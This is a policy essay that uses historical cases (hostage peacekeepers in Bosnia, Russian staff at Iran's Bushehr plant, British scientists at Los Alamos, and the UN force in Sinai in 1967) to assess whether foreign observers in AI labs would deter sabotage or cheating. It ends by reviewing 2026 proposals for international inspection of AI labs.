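Shields had a clearer effect in Bosnia. In 1995 UN peacekeepers were working there in small groups, many in territory held by Bosnian Serb forces. On May 25 and 26, NATO aircraft bombed ammunition depots near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters, after the Serbs ignored an ultimatum about the heavy weapons they kept around Sarajevo. The Serbs seized hundreds of peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely targets while television cameras filmed. NATO stopped the strikes, and the Serbs released the last captives in June.

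The captives also restrained governments other than their own. The United States had no ground troops in Bosnia and favored bombing more than Britain and France did, but NATO needed those two countries' agreement to act, and they had soldiers within the Serbs' reach.

In July, Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area, and captured dozens of the Dutch peacekeepers posted there to protect its people. After NATO planes carried out a small attack on July 11, the Serbs threatened to kill the captives and shell the refugees if the strikes continued, and the Dutch government asked for them to stop. Serb forces took the town and murdered about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys.

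The UN and its member states spent part of that summer moving exposed troops out of the Serbs' reach. The last British soldiers were leaving Goražde, another safe area, when a shell killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market on August 28. The UN commander in Bosnia, General Rupert Smith, avoided publicly blaming the Serbs until those soldiers had crossed Serb-held territory. NATO began bombing the Serbs on August 30. The campaign lasted about two weeks and helped bring them to negotiate.

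Since May, the massacre at Srebrenica had also hardened Western opinion, UN civilian officials had lost their veto over air strikes, and British and French artillery had arrived outside Sarajevo. But Smith's caution shows that the commander on the spot thought he had to get his people out before NATO could bomb freely, and that he did not want the Serbs to guess why he was withdrawing them.

### Bushehr in June 2025

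Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf coast, is Iran's only working nuclear power plant. A West German company began building it in 1975 and left after the Islamic Revolution. Russia later completed the first reactor, which has supplied the grid since 2011, and Iran took full control of it in 2013. Most of the Russians there now work for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, on building two more reactors.

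Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, starting a war that lasted twelve days. On June 19 the Israeli military said it had struck Bushehr, then called the statement a mistake (The National, 2025). The next day President Vladimir Putin said Russia had asked for guarantees for its staff at the nuclear plant there. He said Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had agreed and President Donald Trump had promised his support (TASS, *Russia got assurances from Netanyahu, Trump*). Putin put the permanent staff at 250 and the total, with temporary workers, at up to 600 (The Star, *Russia continues work on Iran's Bushehr nuclear reactor*, 2025). He also said Russia was not evacuating them, but Rosatom's chief executive, Alexei Likhachev, said some had left (The Insider, *Russia evacuates some staff from Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant*).

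Nobody recorded a strike on or near the plant in that war. Netanyahu's promise, as Putin described it, covered the Russians, not the plant itself. But they worked beside the reactor, so Israel could hardly have bombed it without endangering them.

Some in Iran hoped to extend this protection, or at least had reason to. In November, Smagin (2025) pointed out in *Iran's Twelve-Day War Has Only Boosted Its Cooperation With Russia* that Israel had avoided Russian targets, and suggested that Russian projects could serve as "something of a shield" in another war. He thought Israel would be unlikely to target a power station, railway or gas field where Russian companies were working, so attracting more of these companies might give Iran more "safe zones". Smagin also noted that Iran had cut back foreign inspectors' access, which would leave Russia as almost the only major power able to vouch for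 its nuclear program. Iran could therefore get protection from the presence of friendly foreigners without admitting more inspectors.

### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Rosatom evacuated 94 people that day, including employees' children and anyone who wanted to leave (Rodionov, *Russian Rosatom evacuates people from Iran, keeps staff at Bushehr plant*, 2026). Another 639 Russians remained.

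The Jerusalem Post reported that within days Russia officially protested to Israel over a strike in a residential area where plant workers lived. The attackers apparently had not known that the workers lived there. No Russian was hurt. Likhachev told Rosatom's magazine that no strike had directly targeted the plant or the staff's housing, so Moscow may have been playing down the incident in public. About 150 more people had left for Armenia by March 12.

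On March 17 a projectile destroyed a structure 350 meters from the working reactor. It injured nobody and did not damage the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, did not identify the projectile, and at first neither Russia nor Iran blamed anyone. About 480 Russians were still there.

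A week later another projectile landed inside the compound without causing damage, and this time Iran accused the United States and Israel. The Russian foreign ministry called the strike reckless, and 163 Russians left the next morning (The Moscow Times, *Russia 'Deeply Outraged' by Reported Strike on Iran Nuclear Plant Site*, 2026). Iran told the IAEA of a third incident on March 27, again with no damage to the reactor. Russia called for "unequivocal and firm condemnation" (Lyrchikova and Orlova, *Rosatom says situation at Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant keeps deteriorating*, 2026).

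Rosatom then planned to withdraw nearly everyone. Reuters' *Russia will ask US and Israel to cease fire* (2026) quotes Likhachev saying on April 2 that Russia would give Israel and the United States the convoy's route and ask them to hold their fire while it was on the road. Two days later, a projectile fragment from a strike beside the plant killed an Iranian guard there, and the blast affected a building. About 20 minutes after the strike, buses left for the Armenian border with 198 people. The Times of Israel's *Russia said coordinating with IDF on evacuation of workers* (2026) cites a report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan that senior Israeli officers had coordinated the evacuation with senior Russians, but any agreement between them did not prevent the strike.

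By April 13 only 20 Russians remained at the site, managers and staff responsible for equipment safety, according to AFP's *Almost all Russian staff pulled from Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). The working reactor was undamaged, nobody had detected a rise in radiation, and no Russian was reported killed. In May the reactor was running at full capacity.

Russia responded to these strikes by protesting, warning of a disaster worse than Chernobyl, and evacuating people by bus. Smagin (2026), in *Russia Is Meddling for Meddling's Sake in the Middle East*, adds that the war damaged a Russian consulate and an Orthodox church, and destroyed a Caspian port important to Russian trade. The shield he had described five months earlier did not protect these sites. He thought observers could conclude that the United States and Israel could force Russia out of Iran while Moscow did little more than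 issue angry press releases.

Russia did send Iran drones and share intelligence to help it aim its strikes. Smagin interprets this as an attempt to gain bargaining power, particularly over Ukraine, so it was probably not retaliation for endangering the engineers. A fatal strike on the Russian staff might have brought a harsher response, but Moscow moved them out of danger, which also made it less likely that it would have to decide how to respond.

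### Whether the Russians or the reactor protected the plant

The Bushehr plant held 72 metric tons of nuclear fuel and 210 metric tons of spent fuel, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). A direct hit could have spread radioactive material across the Gulf. Bushehr is closer to Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar than to Tehran, and Kuwait gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from desalinated seawater. Those countries host American forces, so Washington had a strong reason to spare the reactor even if no Russians had worked there. Maxim Starchak, a researcher at Queen's University in Canada, made this argument to The Insider in June 2025, saying he expected Israel to leave the plant alone because neither the United States nor other countries would accept a nuclear disaster.

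The plant was also a poor target. It supplies only 1 to 2 percent of Iran's electricity, its spent fuel is badly suited to making weapons, and the IAEA has monitored it from the start. Israel and the United States were mainly interested in the sites where Iran enriched uranium.

Comparing Bushehr with other sites, and with itself at other times, helps to separate these explanations.

| Site and date | Foreign staff | Working reactor | What happened |
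|---|---|---|---|
| Bushehr, November 1987 | Some West Germans | No | An Iraqi raid killed 11 people, one of them a West German engineer |
| Khondab, June 2025 | None reported | No | Israel damaged key buildings |
| Bushehr, June 2025 | Hundreds of Russians | Yes | No recorded strikes |
| Bushehr, March 2026 | About 300 to 640 Russians | Yes | Strikes nearby, one of which destroyed a structure; reactor undamaged |
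| Bushehr, July 2026 | About 20 Russians | Yes | Iran alleged a strike on the perimeter; no reported damage to the reactor |
| Darkhovin, July 2026 | None reported | No | Iran said the United States hit the construction site |

The 1987 raid came late in the Iran–Iraq War, while West Germans were still supervising the unfinished plant. The Los Angeles Times article *Repelled Attack, Iraq Says; Iran Reactor Reported Hit* gives the death toll as 11 and reports that Tehran radio warned of a radioactive release. The killing of a foreign engineer in the raid evidently did not stop Iraq, since Iran reported another Iraqi attack two days later in a message that the IAEA (1987) circulated to its members.

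The two other unfinished reactors had no fuel and, as far as anyone reported, no foreign staff to protect them. Dawn's *Khondab reactor damaged, but no 'radiological consequence' expected* (2025) reports that the IAEA found no nuclear material at Khondab. *Iran claims U.S. hit its nuclear site* (Gambrell and Metz, 2026) reports that Darkhovin, an Iranian project, had barely got beyond clearing the ground, and that the IAEA had found no nuclear material there either.

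In this small set of cases, attackers spared working reactors and hit sites that had none. The number of foreigners predicts the outcomes less well. Projectiles landed around Bushehr in March 2026, when hundreds of Russians were there, and the reactor was still intact in July, when there were about 20. This suggests that fear of radiation was enough to protect the reactor.

However, the comparison is weak in places. All the rows with a working reactor are about the same reactor, and a ceasefire was in effect for much of the time after the Russians left. Iraq had little to fear from West Germany in 1987, whereas Israel wanted to keep its relations with Russia. A better test would be an unfueled site with many Russians present during an Israeli bombing campaign. The two reactors Rosatom is building at Bushehr would provide this test if they were not next to a working reactor.

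The staff probably did affect how the attackers behaved around the plant. If Kan's report is correct, senior Israeli officers coordinated the evacuation, presumably because killing a busload of Russians would have caused a crisis with Moscow. But that concern was for the people, so it no longer applied once they had left. Any protection the reactor had because of its fuel remained after the evacuation.

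### Withdrawal as a warning

A government that plans to attack a place has an obvious reason to bring its people home first. UN inspectors twice left Iraq shortly before an attack. On December 16, 1998, the chief inspector, Richard Butler, withdrew his staff on an American diplomat's advice, and American and British bombing began that night. On March 18, 2003, the UN withdrew another team, two days before the American-led invasion. Both times, Iraqi officials could have inferred from the departures at the airport that an attack was coming.

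Russia was not planning to attack Iran, so its evacuations showed only how dangerous Moscow thought the site had become. Likhachev said in June 2026 that specialists would return once the risk of strikes was minimal, according to Interfax's *Rosatom CEO* (2026). The fighting resumed in July, and on July 9 an Iranian official said the United States had hit the plant's perimeter. When asked, the American military referred to a list of targets that did not mention the plant, according to Gambrell's *U.S. and Iran exchange intensifying fire across the Mideast* (2026).

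In August the first five specialists returned, bringing the total to 25. Likhachev said a return to prewar conditions would have to wait for a final agreement between the United States and Iran (World Nuclear News, *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant*). By mid-November 180 were at the plant, and Rosatom planned to have 300 there soon, according to RIA Novosti's *Лихачев рассказал об увеличении числа сотрудников "Росатома" на АЭС "Бушер"* (2026).

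The Russians at Bushehr left when attacks seemed likely and returned when the danger fell. There would therefore be more of them at the plant in quiet periods even if their presence never prevented a strike, which makes it easy to overestimate how much they protected it. A fall in their numbers may be a good warning of an attack but have little influence on whether it happens.

A state that withdraws its observers from a site loses its view of it, sometimes for a long time. After the bombing of December 1998, Iraq kept UN inspectors out for almost four years. 1News (2026) reported that Iran refused to let the IAEA visit the enrichment sites the United States bombed in June 2025. A state that pulled its observers out of an AI lab in order to attack it would have to assume they would not return.

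### Observers as protection against sabotage

A leading AI state could welcome foreigners for the same reason as Iran. Some strategists expect states to sabotage rival AI projects that frighten them. American officials who disliked the idea of being watched might still accept Chinese observers in a large data center if that made Beijing more reluctant to attack it.

The protection observers gave would depend partly on how much Beijing would lose by recalling them before an attack. Suppose Beijing values stopping an American training run at 100 and expects to lose 60 from retaliation for a physical attack. A surprise attack has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, so it is worth 80 minus 60, or 20. If Beijing would lose another 30 by killing its own engineers, the attack is worth −10 and it holds back. Recalling the engineers avoids that loss but warns the Americans. If the warning cuts the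 chance of success to 50 percent, the attack is still worth −10, but if it cuts the chance only to 70 percent, the attack is worth 10, and Beijing will recall its engineers and go ahead.

The observers protect the data center only if Beijing would lose enough by killing them and also by withdrawing them. In this example, each loss has to exceed 20. Even if the American government is confident that Beijing would never kill its own engineers, the data center might not be safe, because Beijing could withdraw them before attacking.

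How much a warning helps depends on what the attacker wants to destroy. A company could copy a model's weights to another site within a day or so, but it could not move the building, the power supply or tens of thousands of chips. The warning would also be less useful if Beijing could disguise the withdrawal of its observers. Likhachev called the departure of 108 Russians on April 13 a "final rotation", and a government whose observers rotated every few months could delay sending the next group. The host might also mistake an ordinary gap between groups for preparations to attack.

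The two countries could agree on a minimum number of observers and a notice period for withdrawals. That would make surprise harder, but it would also oblige the sending state to leave people in the building when it most feared for their safety. Rosatom remained free to withdraw its staff, and Iran helped it do so. Iran needed Russia's reactors and weapons, and would have gained little by trapping its engineers.

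The United States and China need each other's goodwill less in that way. Bosnian Serbs took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage within days of an air strike, even though the peacekeepers were armed and had a UN mandate. A country that hosted AI observers and expected sabotage could get similar leverage over their government more quietly, through a visa problem or a spying case. China, for instance, already stops some foreigners from leaving while it investigates them, including a Wells Fargo banker in 2025.

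Observers would protect only the places where they worked. The Russians at Bushehr did not protect Khondab or the enrichment plants, and Chinese engineers in a San Francisco office would not protect a data center in Texas. The host would want observers at the data centers it most feared losing, and inspectors might well want to be there too. But the host could not use them to protect a secret project without revealing the project to them. It would also lose their protection if it sent them home to hide something, so a host that fears sabotage has a modest reason to let them stay. Detaining them would preserve the protection unless their government decided to attack anyway.

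## Foreigners sent away from Los Alamos and the Sinai

Iran wanted the Russians to stay at Bushehr, and Russia decided when they left. In other cases, the host country ended the arrangement. The United States stopped sharing atomic secrets with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had worked in its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Egypt ordered a United Nations force out of the Sinai in May 1967, less than three weeks before a war with Israel.

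### British scientists at Los Alamos

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic research, and Churchill was slow to reply when Roosevelt proposed working together. The American project soon overtook the British one. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". By early 1943 American officials were withholding most of their results, and Churchill spent months persuading Roosevelt to overrule them.

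The two leaders signed the secret *Quebec Agreement* (1943) that August. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully. A joint committee would decide case by case what to share about the design and operation of large plants. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

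About two dozen scientists from the British mission then worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Rudolf Peierls led a group studying implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates, and William Penney calculated the effects of the blast. They had come to help build a weapon, not to check that the United States was keeping its word, but they were foreigners inside the leading state's most secret laboratory, as resident observers would be. The Americans did not let British scientists visit Hanford, the site in Washington State that produced the plutonium.

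In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and agreed that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", in the words of *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project.) On paper, the United States could not stop sharing unless Britain agreed. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. The British sent them a photocopy in July 1945, but the American copy turned up only years later, misfiled among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide.

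### How the sharing ended

In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Within months they disagreed about what this meant, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Truman told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

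American officials also objected that they might have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which could disrupt negotiations there on the international control of atomic energy. And they doubted it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. The talks broke down in the spring of 1946.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1. It created a category of "restricted data", which included most information about making weapons and their nuclear material, and it made no exception for allies. Few legislators who passed it had heard of the Quebec Agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, its sponsor, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if Congress had seen the agreement. That was easy to say six years later, but secrecy had certainly made the promise easier to break. Nobody in Congress could accuse Truman of breaking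 a promise they did not know about, so he faced none of Fearon's audience costs. Britain did not publish the agreement until 1954, as a command paper, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

A host can break its promise while foreign staff are still working there. The Americans did not have to expel the British scientists from Los Alamos, because most of them wanted to go home after the war. The last, Ernest Titterton, stayed until April 1947, eight months after Truman signed the McMahon Act, but his presence did not restore the exchange of information with London.

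### What the cut-off cost the United States

Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic project during the war and was entitled to American help in restarting it. But Britain had already made that sacrifice, so Truman lost nothing by ignoring the argument. Attlee also complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on raw materials, where they gained most.

Britain's real leverage was uranium ore. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split newly available ore equally. Britain could not yet use its half, so its ore piled up while the American program ran short. In November 1947 the United States decided to reopen negotiations. Arneson lists five American aims, four of which were to get the British stockpile, secure a satisfactory share of the ore from the Belgian Congo, limit how much ore Britain could store, and get British help in buying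 from South Africa. The fifth was to tidy up the wartime agreements.

The resulting arrangement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the ore. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their law allowed, but they shared less than Britain wanted. Britain could not easily bargain harder because it needed American loans and military protection.

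None of this suggests that the scientists' presence made the cut-off more harmful to the United States. Their main work was finished by the end of 1945, so the United States lost little when they left. The partnership as a whole did give Britain some leverage, because the two governments had set up a joint body during the war to buy uranium ore, which the Americans still needed. The ore would have been just as valuable if the scientists had never gone to Los Alamos.

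### What the scientists took home

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. Penney led the design and could draw on what he and his colleagues had learned at Los Alamos. Britain tested a plutonium implosion device off the coast of Western Australia on October 3, 1952. It worked on the same principle as the Nagasaki bomb.

The British knew much less about making plutonium on a large scale, partly because the Americans had kept them out of Hanford. Attlee had asked Truman for help with this, and Truman had refused. British engineers designed their own reactors, using some experience from a wartime laboratory in Canada.

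Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the mission who had worked on implosion, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The Americans had admitted him because the British vouched for him. His arrest in February 1950 ended a new round of talks on restoring cooperation. A state that let foreigners into an AI lab would also have to worry that they might pass what they learned to others, even if it trusted the government that had sent them.

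Britain tested a hydrogen bomb successfully in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In July 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own. Only Britain qualified, and it signed a Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States that month, almost twelve years after the Atomic Energy Act.

What the scientists learned at Los Alamos probably helped Britain regain access by making it easier to build the weapons that qualified it for the agreement. Sputnik had also made the US government more eager to pool its efforts with allies, so the British bombs alone may not have been enough.

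Foreigners who are sent away keep what they have learned, which can reduce what the host gains by excluding them. In the earlier example, a host that would gain 100 by defecting and face a penalty of 200 was deterred only if the chance of a response exceeded 50 percent. If the departing foreigners knew enough to help their own country catch up sooner, the host's gain might fall to 70, and any chance above 35 percent would deter it. This effect lasts only as long as their knowledge stays useful. Penney could still use the principles of a 1945 bomb in 1952, but an AI lab might replace its training methods within months.

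### A force that depended on Egypt's consent

In the fall of 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalized the Suez Canal. The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Emergency Force to supervise a ceasefire. The following March, as the last Israeli troops withdrew, the force took up positions along Egypt's border with Israel and around the Gaza Strip, which Egypt controlled. It also went to Sharm el Sheikh, which overlooks the Strait of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port.

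The Assembly had no power to station the force in Egypt without the government's consent. Egypt's foreign minister said in November 1956 that a fire brigade could not claim a right to stay in the house after putting out the fire. Israel's representative had warned a few days earlier that Egypt could prepare for war behind the force and then dismiss it.

The Assembly's solution was to station the force on both sides of the line, but Israel refused to have it. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had already said that Israel would not accept foreign troops on its territory, whatever they were called. As a result, only Egypt had UN soldiers to expel. UN Secretary-General U Thant later wrote in his *Report by the Secretary-General* that a force on both sides would not necessarily have stopped working as a buffer when Egypt's consent ended.

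The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967) shows how little the force could do alone. It had 3,378 members from seven countries. About 1,800 of them were available to police a line of 295 miles, or six per mile. They carried light weapons and could shoot only in self-defense, as a last resort. The force worked because Egypt had voluntarily kept its army out of a zone along the line for more than ten years. The UN soldiers also needed Egypt's permission to stay in the Sinai, whereas the Western powers in Berlin had occupation rights that did not depend on their opponent's permission.

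### From the first letter to the war

On May 13, 1967, the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops near Syria. Egypt moved its army into the Sinai. At 10 p.m. on May 16, an Egyptian brigadier gave the UN commander, General Indar Jit Rikhye of India, a letter from the Egyptian chief of staff, Mohammed Fawzy. Fawzy asked Rikhye to withdraw the UN troops from the border immediately. Rikhye replied that he took orders only from the secretary-general.

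U Thant told the Egyptian ambassador in New York that evening that Egypt could withdraw its consent, but the request had to come from the government. He said he would also treat a request for a partial or temporary withdrawal as a request to leave altogether. The force was there to prevent fighting, he explained, so it could not stand aside to let the two armies resume it. Inspectors would face a similar choice if an AI lab asked them to stay away from one building for a month.

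Egyptian troops acted before the diplomats had settled the matter. They occupied a UN observation post on May 17 and forced Yugoslav sentries out of others the next day. The sentries did not resist, because they had no mandate to use force. At Sharm el Sheikh, where the UN had 32 men, Egyptian officers said they had come to take over the camp and demanded an answer within 15 minutes.

On the morning of May 18, U Thant asked the Israeli ambassador whether the force could move to Israel's side of the line, and the ambassador called the idea entirely unacceptable. Egypt's formal request reached U Thant at noon. He consulted an advisory committee of member states at five o'clock and accepted the request about two hours later.

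On May 22, while U Thant was traveling to Cairo to meet Nasser, Egypt announced that it would again block Israeli shipping through the Strait of Tiran. Israel had said it would consider this a cause for war. The first UN troops left on May 29. On June 5, 18 days after Egypt formally requested their withdrawal, Israel attacked Egypt and within days captured Gaza and the Sinai.

### The peacekeepers who died

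The Canadian contingent had flown out by May 31, but nearly all the other peacekeepers were still in the area when the war began. Fourteen Indians and a Brazilian died, and 17 peacekeepers were wounded. Israeli aircraft strafed a UN convoy, a mine killed other peacekeepers, and artillery and mortar fire hit the camps and the headquarters in Gaza.

India's government called the Israeli attacks "callous, deliberate and unprovoked" in a protest reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 June 1967 from the Permanent Representative of India* (1967). The government said that Israel had promised to spare UN camps and had then shelled one, and that the convoy's vehicles were painted white. It demanded compensation for the families and reserved the right to take further action under international law. U Thant also protested to Israel. A government spokesman told the upper house of India's parliament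 that India had asked the Security Council for an unqualified guarantee of the survivors' safety (Rajya Sabha (1967)).

None of the countries that had sent troops took military action. Gaza was too dangerous and the remaining soldiers were short of water, food and medicine, so they left through the Israeli port of Ashdod with Israel's cooperation. India therefore needed Israel's help to get its soldiers out while it was accusing Israel of killing others.

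A defender of tripwires could fairly object that these soldiers were never meant to serve as one. The sending states had not promised to fight for Egypt or Israel, and India had no practical way to punish Israel by force. Slack's finding that a tripwire must be backed by the capacity to escalate would lead us to expect a weak response. The objection matters for AI labs because inspectors from an international body might come from countries with equally little power over the host.

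### The dispute over U Thant's decision

Critics accused U Thant of taking only hours to remove the last barrier to war. Their best legal evidence was a private memorandum that his predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld, who had negotiated the force's entry with Nasser, wrote in August 1957. According to the extract in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)*, Hammarskjöld had told Egypt's ambassador that Egypt could not withdraw consent before the force had finished its tasks, and that Egypt and the UN would have to negotiate if they disagreed about whether the tasks were complete.

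The memorandum became public in June 1967. Egypt's UN delegation said its government had never known of it and was not bound by it, according to JTA's *Thant Mum on the Document Egyptians Claim Lack of Knowledge*. U Thant called it a private paper with no official standing. He also pointed out that the published understanding of November 1956 concerned ending that year's war. The UN made the force a long-term buffer only in February 1957, and Egypt never promised to let it stay for that purpose. Even if Hammarskjöld's interpretation was correct, Egypt could have argued that the original task was finished.

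U Thant's practical case was even stronger. Egyptian troops had taken over UN posts before the formal request arrived, and the force could not get supplies without Egypt's cooperation. India and Yugoslavia, which together supplied nearly half the force, had already said they would bring their contingents home. No member state asked for an immediate meeting of the Security Council or the General Assembly, and the Council took no action when it first met on May 24.

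The British diplomat Brian Urquhart, who worked for U Thant at the time, considered him a scapegoat. Urquhart writes in *Character Sketches* that U Thant was legally bound to comply, and that no government supported his attempt to change Nasser's mind in Cairo.

Franco (2025), in *Falling from Grace*, a thesis on UN peacemaking, accepts that U Thant had good reasons but thinks he handled the crisis badly, because insisting on a formal request for complete withdrawal left Egypt no easy way to ask for less. Hammarskjöld had dealt with a similar Egyptian buildup in 1960 through quiet mediation, and it ended without a war. Franco also argues that the defense minister, Abd al-Hakim Amer, had the first letter sent without Nasser's approval. The foreign ministry did not know its contents, and Nasser had considered removing the force in 1965 and 1966 and decided against it. If Nasser was stuck with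 a letter he had not approved, a private conversation might have let him back down, although Franco concedes that U Thant could not have known this.

Part of this argument relies on the memoirs of Mahmoud Riad, the Egyptian foreign minister, who said the letter was not meant to remove the force from Sharm el Sheikh or Gaza. But according to the United Nations report, the brigadier who delivered it demanded control of Sharm el Sheikh that same night. Either Riad remembered the request as narrower than it was, or the army was already asking for more than the politicians intended.

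A few days' delay would not have restored the buffer, because the Egyptian army was already on the line. It might have given Nasser time to reconsider, but his foreign minister warned U Thant that Nasser would sternly rebuff an appeal. U Thant probably could not have saved the force, though he might have made its departure less abrupt.

### Refusing to leave

Britain had the better legal claim, because the Hyde Park document required joint agreement to end the collaboration. But the scientists could not have enforced that claim by refusing to leave, because the United States was withholding reactor information that they could not have learned by staying at Los Alamos.

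For two days after the first letter, Rikhye refused to withdraw the UN soldiers, and the Egyptian army moved in around them. To hold out longer, they would have had to fight their hosts with light weapons or sit behind Egyptian lines as what U Thant called a "silent and helpless witness". The garrison in Berlin could also have been surrounded, but the governments that sent it were prepared to supply it by air and, if necessary, to fight for it. Civilian engineers whose visas the host had canceled would be in a weaker position than Rikhye's soldiers.

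Egypt did suffer heavy losses, but the response came from Israel, which had no soldiers in the force. Israel was reacting mainly to the blockade and the army on its border, so we cannot treat the war as a penalty for the expulsion alone. But the force had been an obstacle to both, and removing it made them more alarming. If inspectors in an AI lab worked for an international body, the host would probably have more to fear from the rival that relied on their reports than from the inspectors' home countries.

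That rival would need time to respond. Israel had nearly three weeks between the first letter and the war, and an army it could mobilize. But the force stopped working as a buffer almost at once, and Egypt announced the blockade four days after formally asking the force to leave. Britain needed six years to test a bomb and almost twelve to regain access to American designs. If a host could finish a forbidden training run within weeks of expelling its observers, a response as slow as Britain's would come too late.

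The departing UN soldiers knew little that Israel could not see from its own side of the line. AI inspectors would know more, as the British scientists did. They would remember how many chips the lab had, where it kept them and which researchers led its most important projects. Their government could use this information for some time to judge what the lab might be doing, even if the lab's training methods changed quickly, because a data center takes much longer to replace. But a host that thought ahead would limit what inspectors could learn, as the Americans did at Hanford.

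## Proposals to put foreign inspectors in AI labs

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would put foreigners in AI labs to check that the host was keeping its word, which was not the role of the British scientists at Los Alamos. The proposals mostly discuss whether inspectors would catch a cheater, and they rely on threats to chips and data centers to deter cheating.

### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja propose giving American and Chinese inspectors the same view of an AI company that its head of computer security has, but no power to change anything. The inspectors could read employees' messages, work logs and code, and records of how the company used its chips. They would also work on site, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so a company would mainly have to share what it already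 collects. The inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for violations.

With this access, inspectors could check compliance with fairly detailed rules. For example, if the agreement banned AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors could find out what the jobs using the most chips were for. They could also confirm that a data center was equipped to run finished models but not to train new ones.

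But inspectors who can only read records cannot stop a training run, so deterrence would still depend on whether their government responds. In the earlier example, the host kept its word only if the chance of a response exceeded 50 percent. If inspectors detected 95 percent of breaches, their government would have to respond to more than about 53 percent of the breaches it knew about.

If either country refuses to admit inspectors or later throws them out, Choussat and Khoja propose falling back on export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks, such as corrupting a lab's training data. A government could take any of these measures without ever having sent inspectors, but inspectors would help by showing it when to act.

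Export controls work slowly, because a lab can keep using the chips it already has. They would seriously hurt a host that expected to compete for years, but not one that expected to win within months. Cyberattacks could ruin a training run much sooner, but they are hard to use as a threat. A government might not be believed unless it revealed how it could break into a lab, and revealing that would help the lab keep it out.

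China can put pressure on suppliers too. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and that the United States was still negotiating over the supply a year later. China has therefore shown that it will withhold materials American industry needs, though it did so in a trade dispute.

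The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. For export controls to support an agreement, it would probably have to relax some of them at the start so that it could threaten to restore them.

Choussat and Khoja expect companies to object that foreign inspectors would learn their trade secrets. They reply that states can already steal these secrets by hacking the labs or bribing employees, so the companies would lose little. If so, admitting inspectors would be a weak signal of good faith, since the host would be giving up secrets it could not have kept anyway. But a host that expects its rival to copy each advance within weeks also has less reason to break an agreement for a temporary lead.

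Choussat and Khoja cite as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Cheating was risky because each country kept a large nuclear arsenal and could have expanded it if the other had cheated, not because inspectors were present.

### The four transparency options in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

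In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centers. Each country sends auditors to the other's data centers and chip factories. Devices do most of the monitoring, and the auditors make sure that nobody has tampered with the devices and that new chips go where they should.

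The plan's authors considered four ways to handle what goes on inside the research centers.

| Option | Who sees the research | What may leave the site | Share of new algorithms expected to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public | Nearly everything except model weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors from both countries | Reports both sides approve, model weights, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
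| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site | Model weights, which go to data centers that serve customers | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No new research | None |

They call the percentages very rough. The first is below 100 because some advances depend on large datasets that would stay inside.

They recommend total research transparency, partly because Kokotajlo doubts that auditors would notice enough. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he imagines employees waiting for a monthly inspector to leave and then doing as they like for weeks. Even permanent auditors could be too few or see only part of the building, and a company might convince them that a dangerous project was harmless safety research. If the public could read the logs as researchers worked, rival companies and foreign governments would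 also be looking for violations.

Publication would also reduce the gain from defecting. A company that had to publish a new training method immediately would have little reason to race to find it. But every secret project in the world could also use the method. The plan accepts this risk on the expectation that secret projects would have too few chips to catch up.

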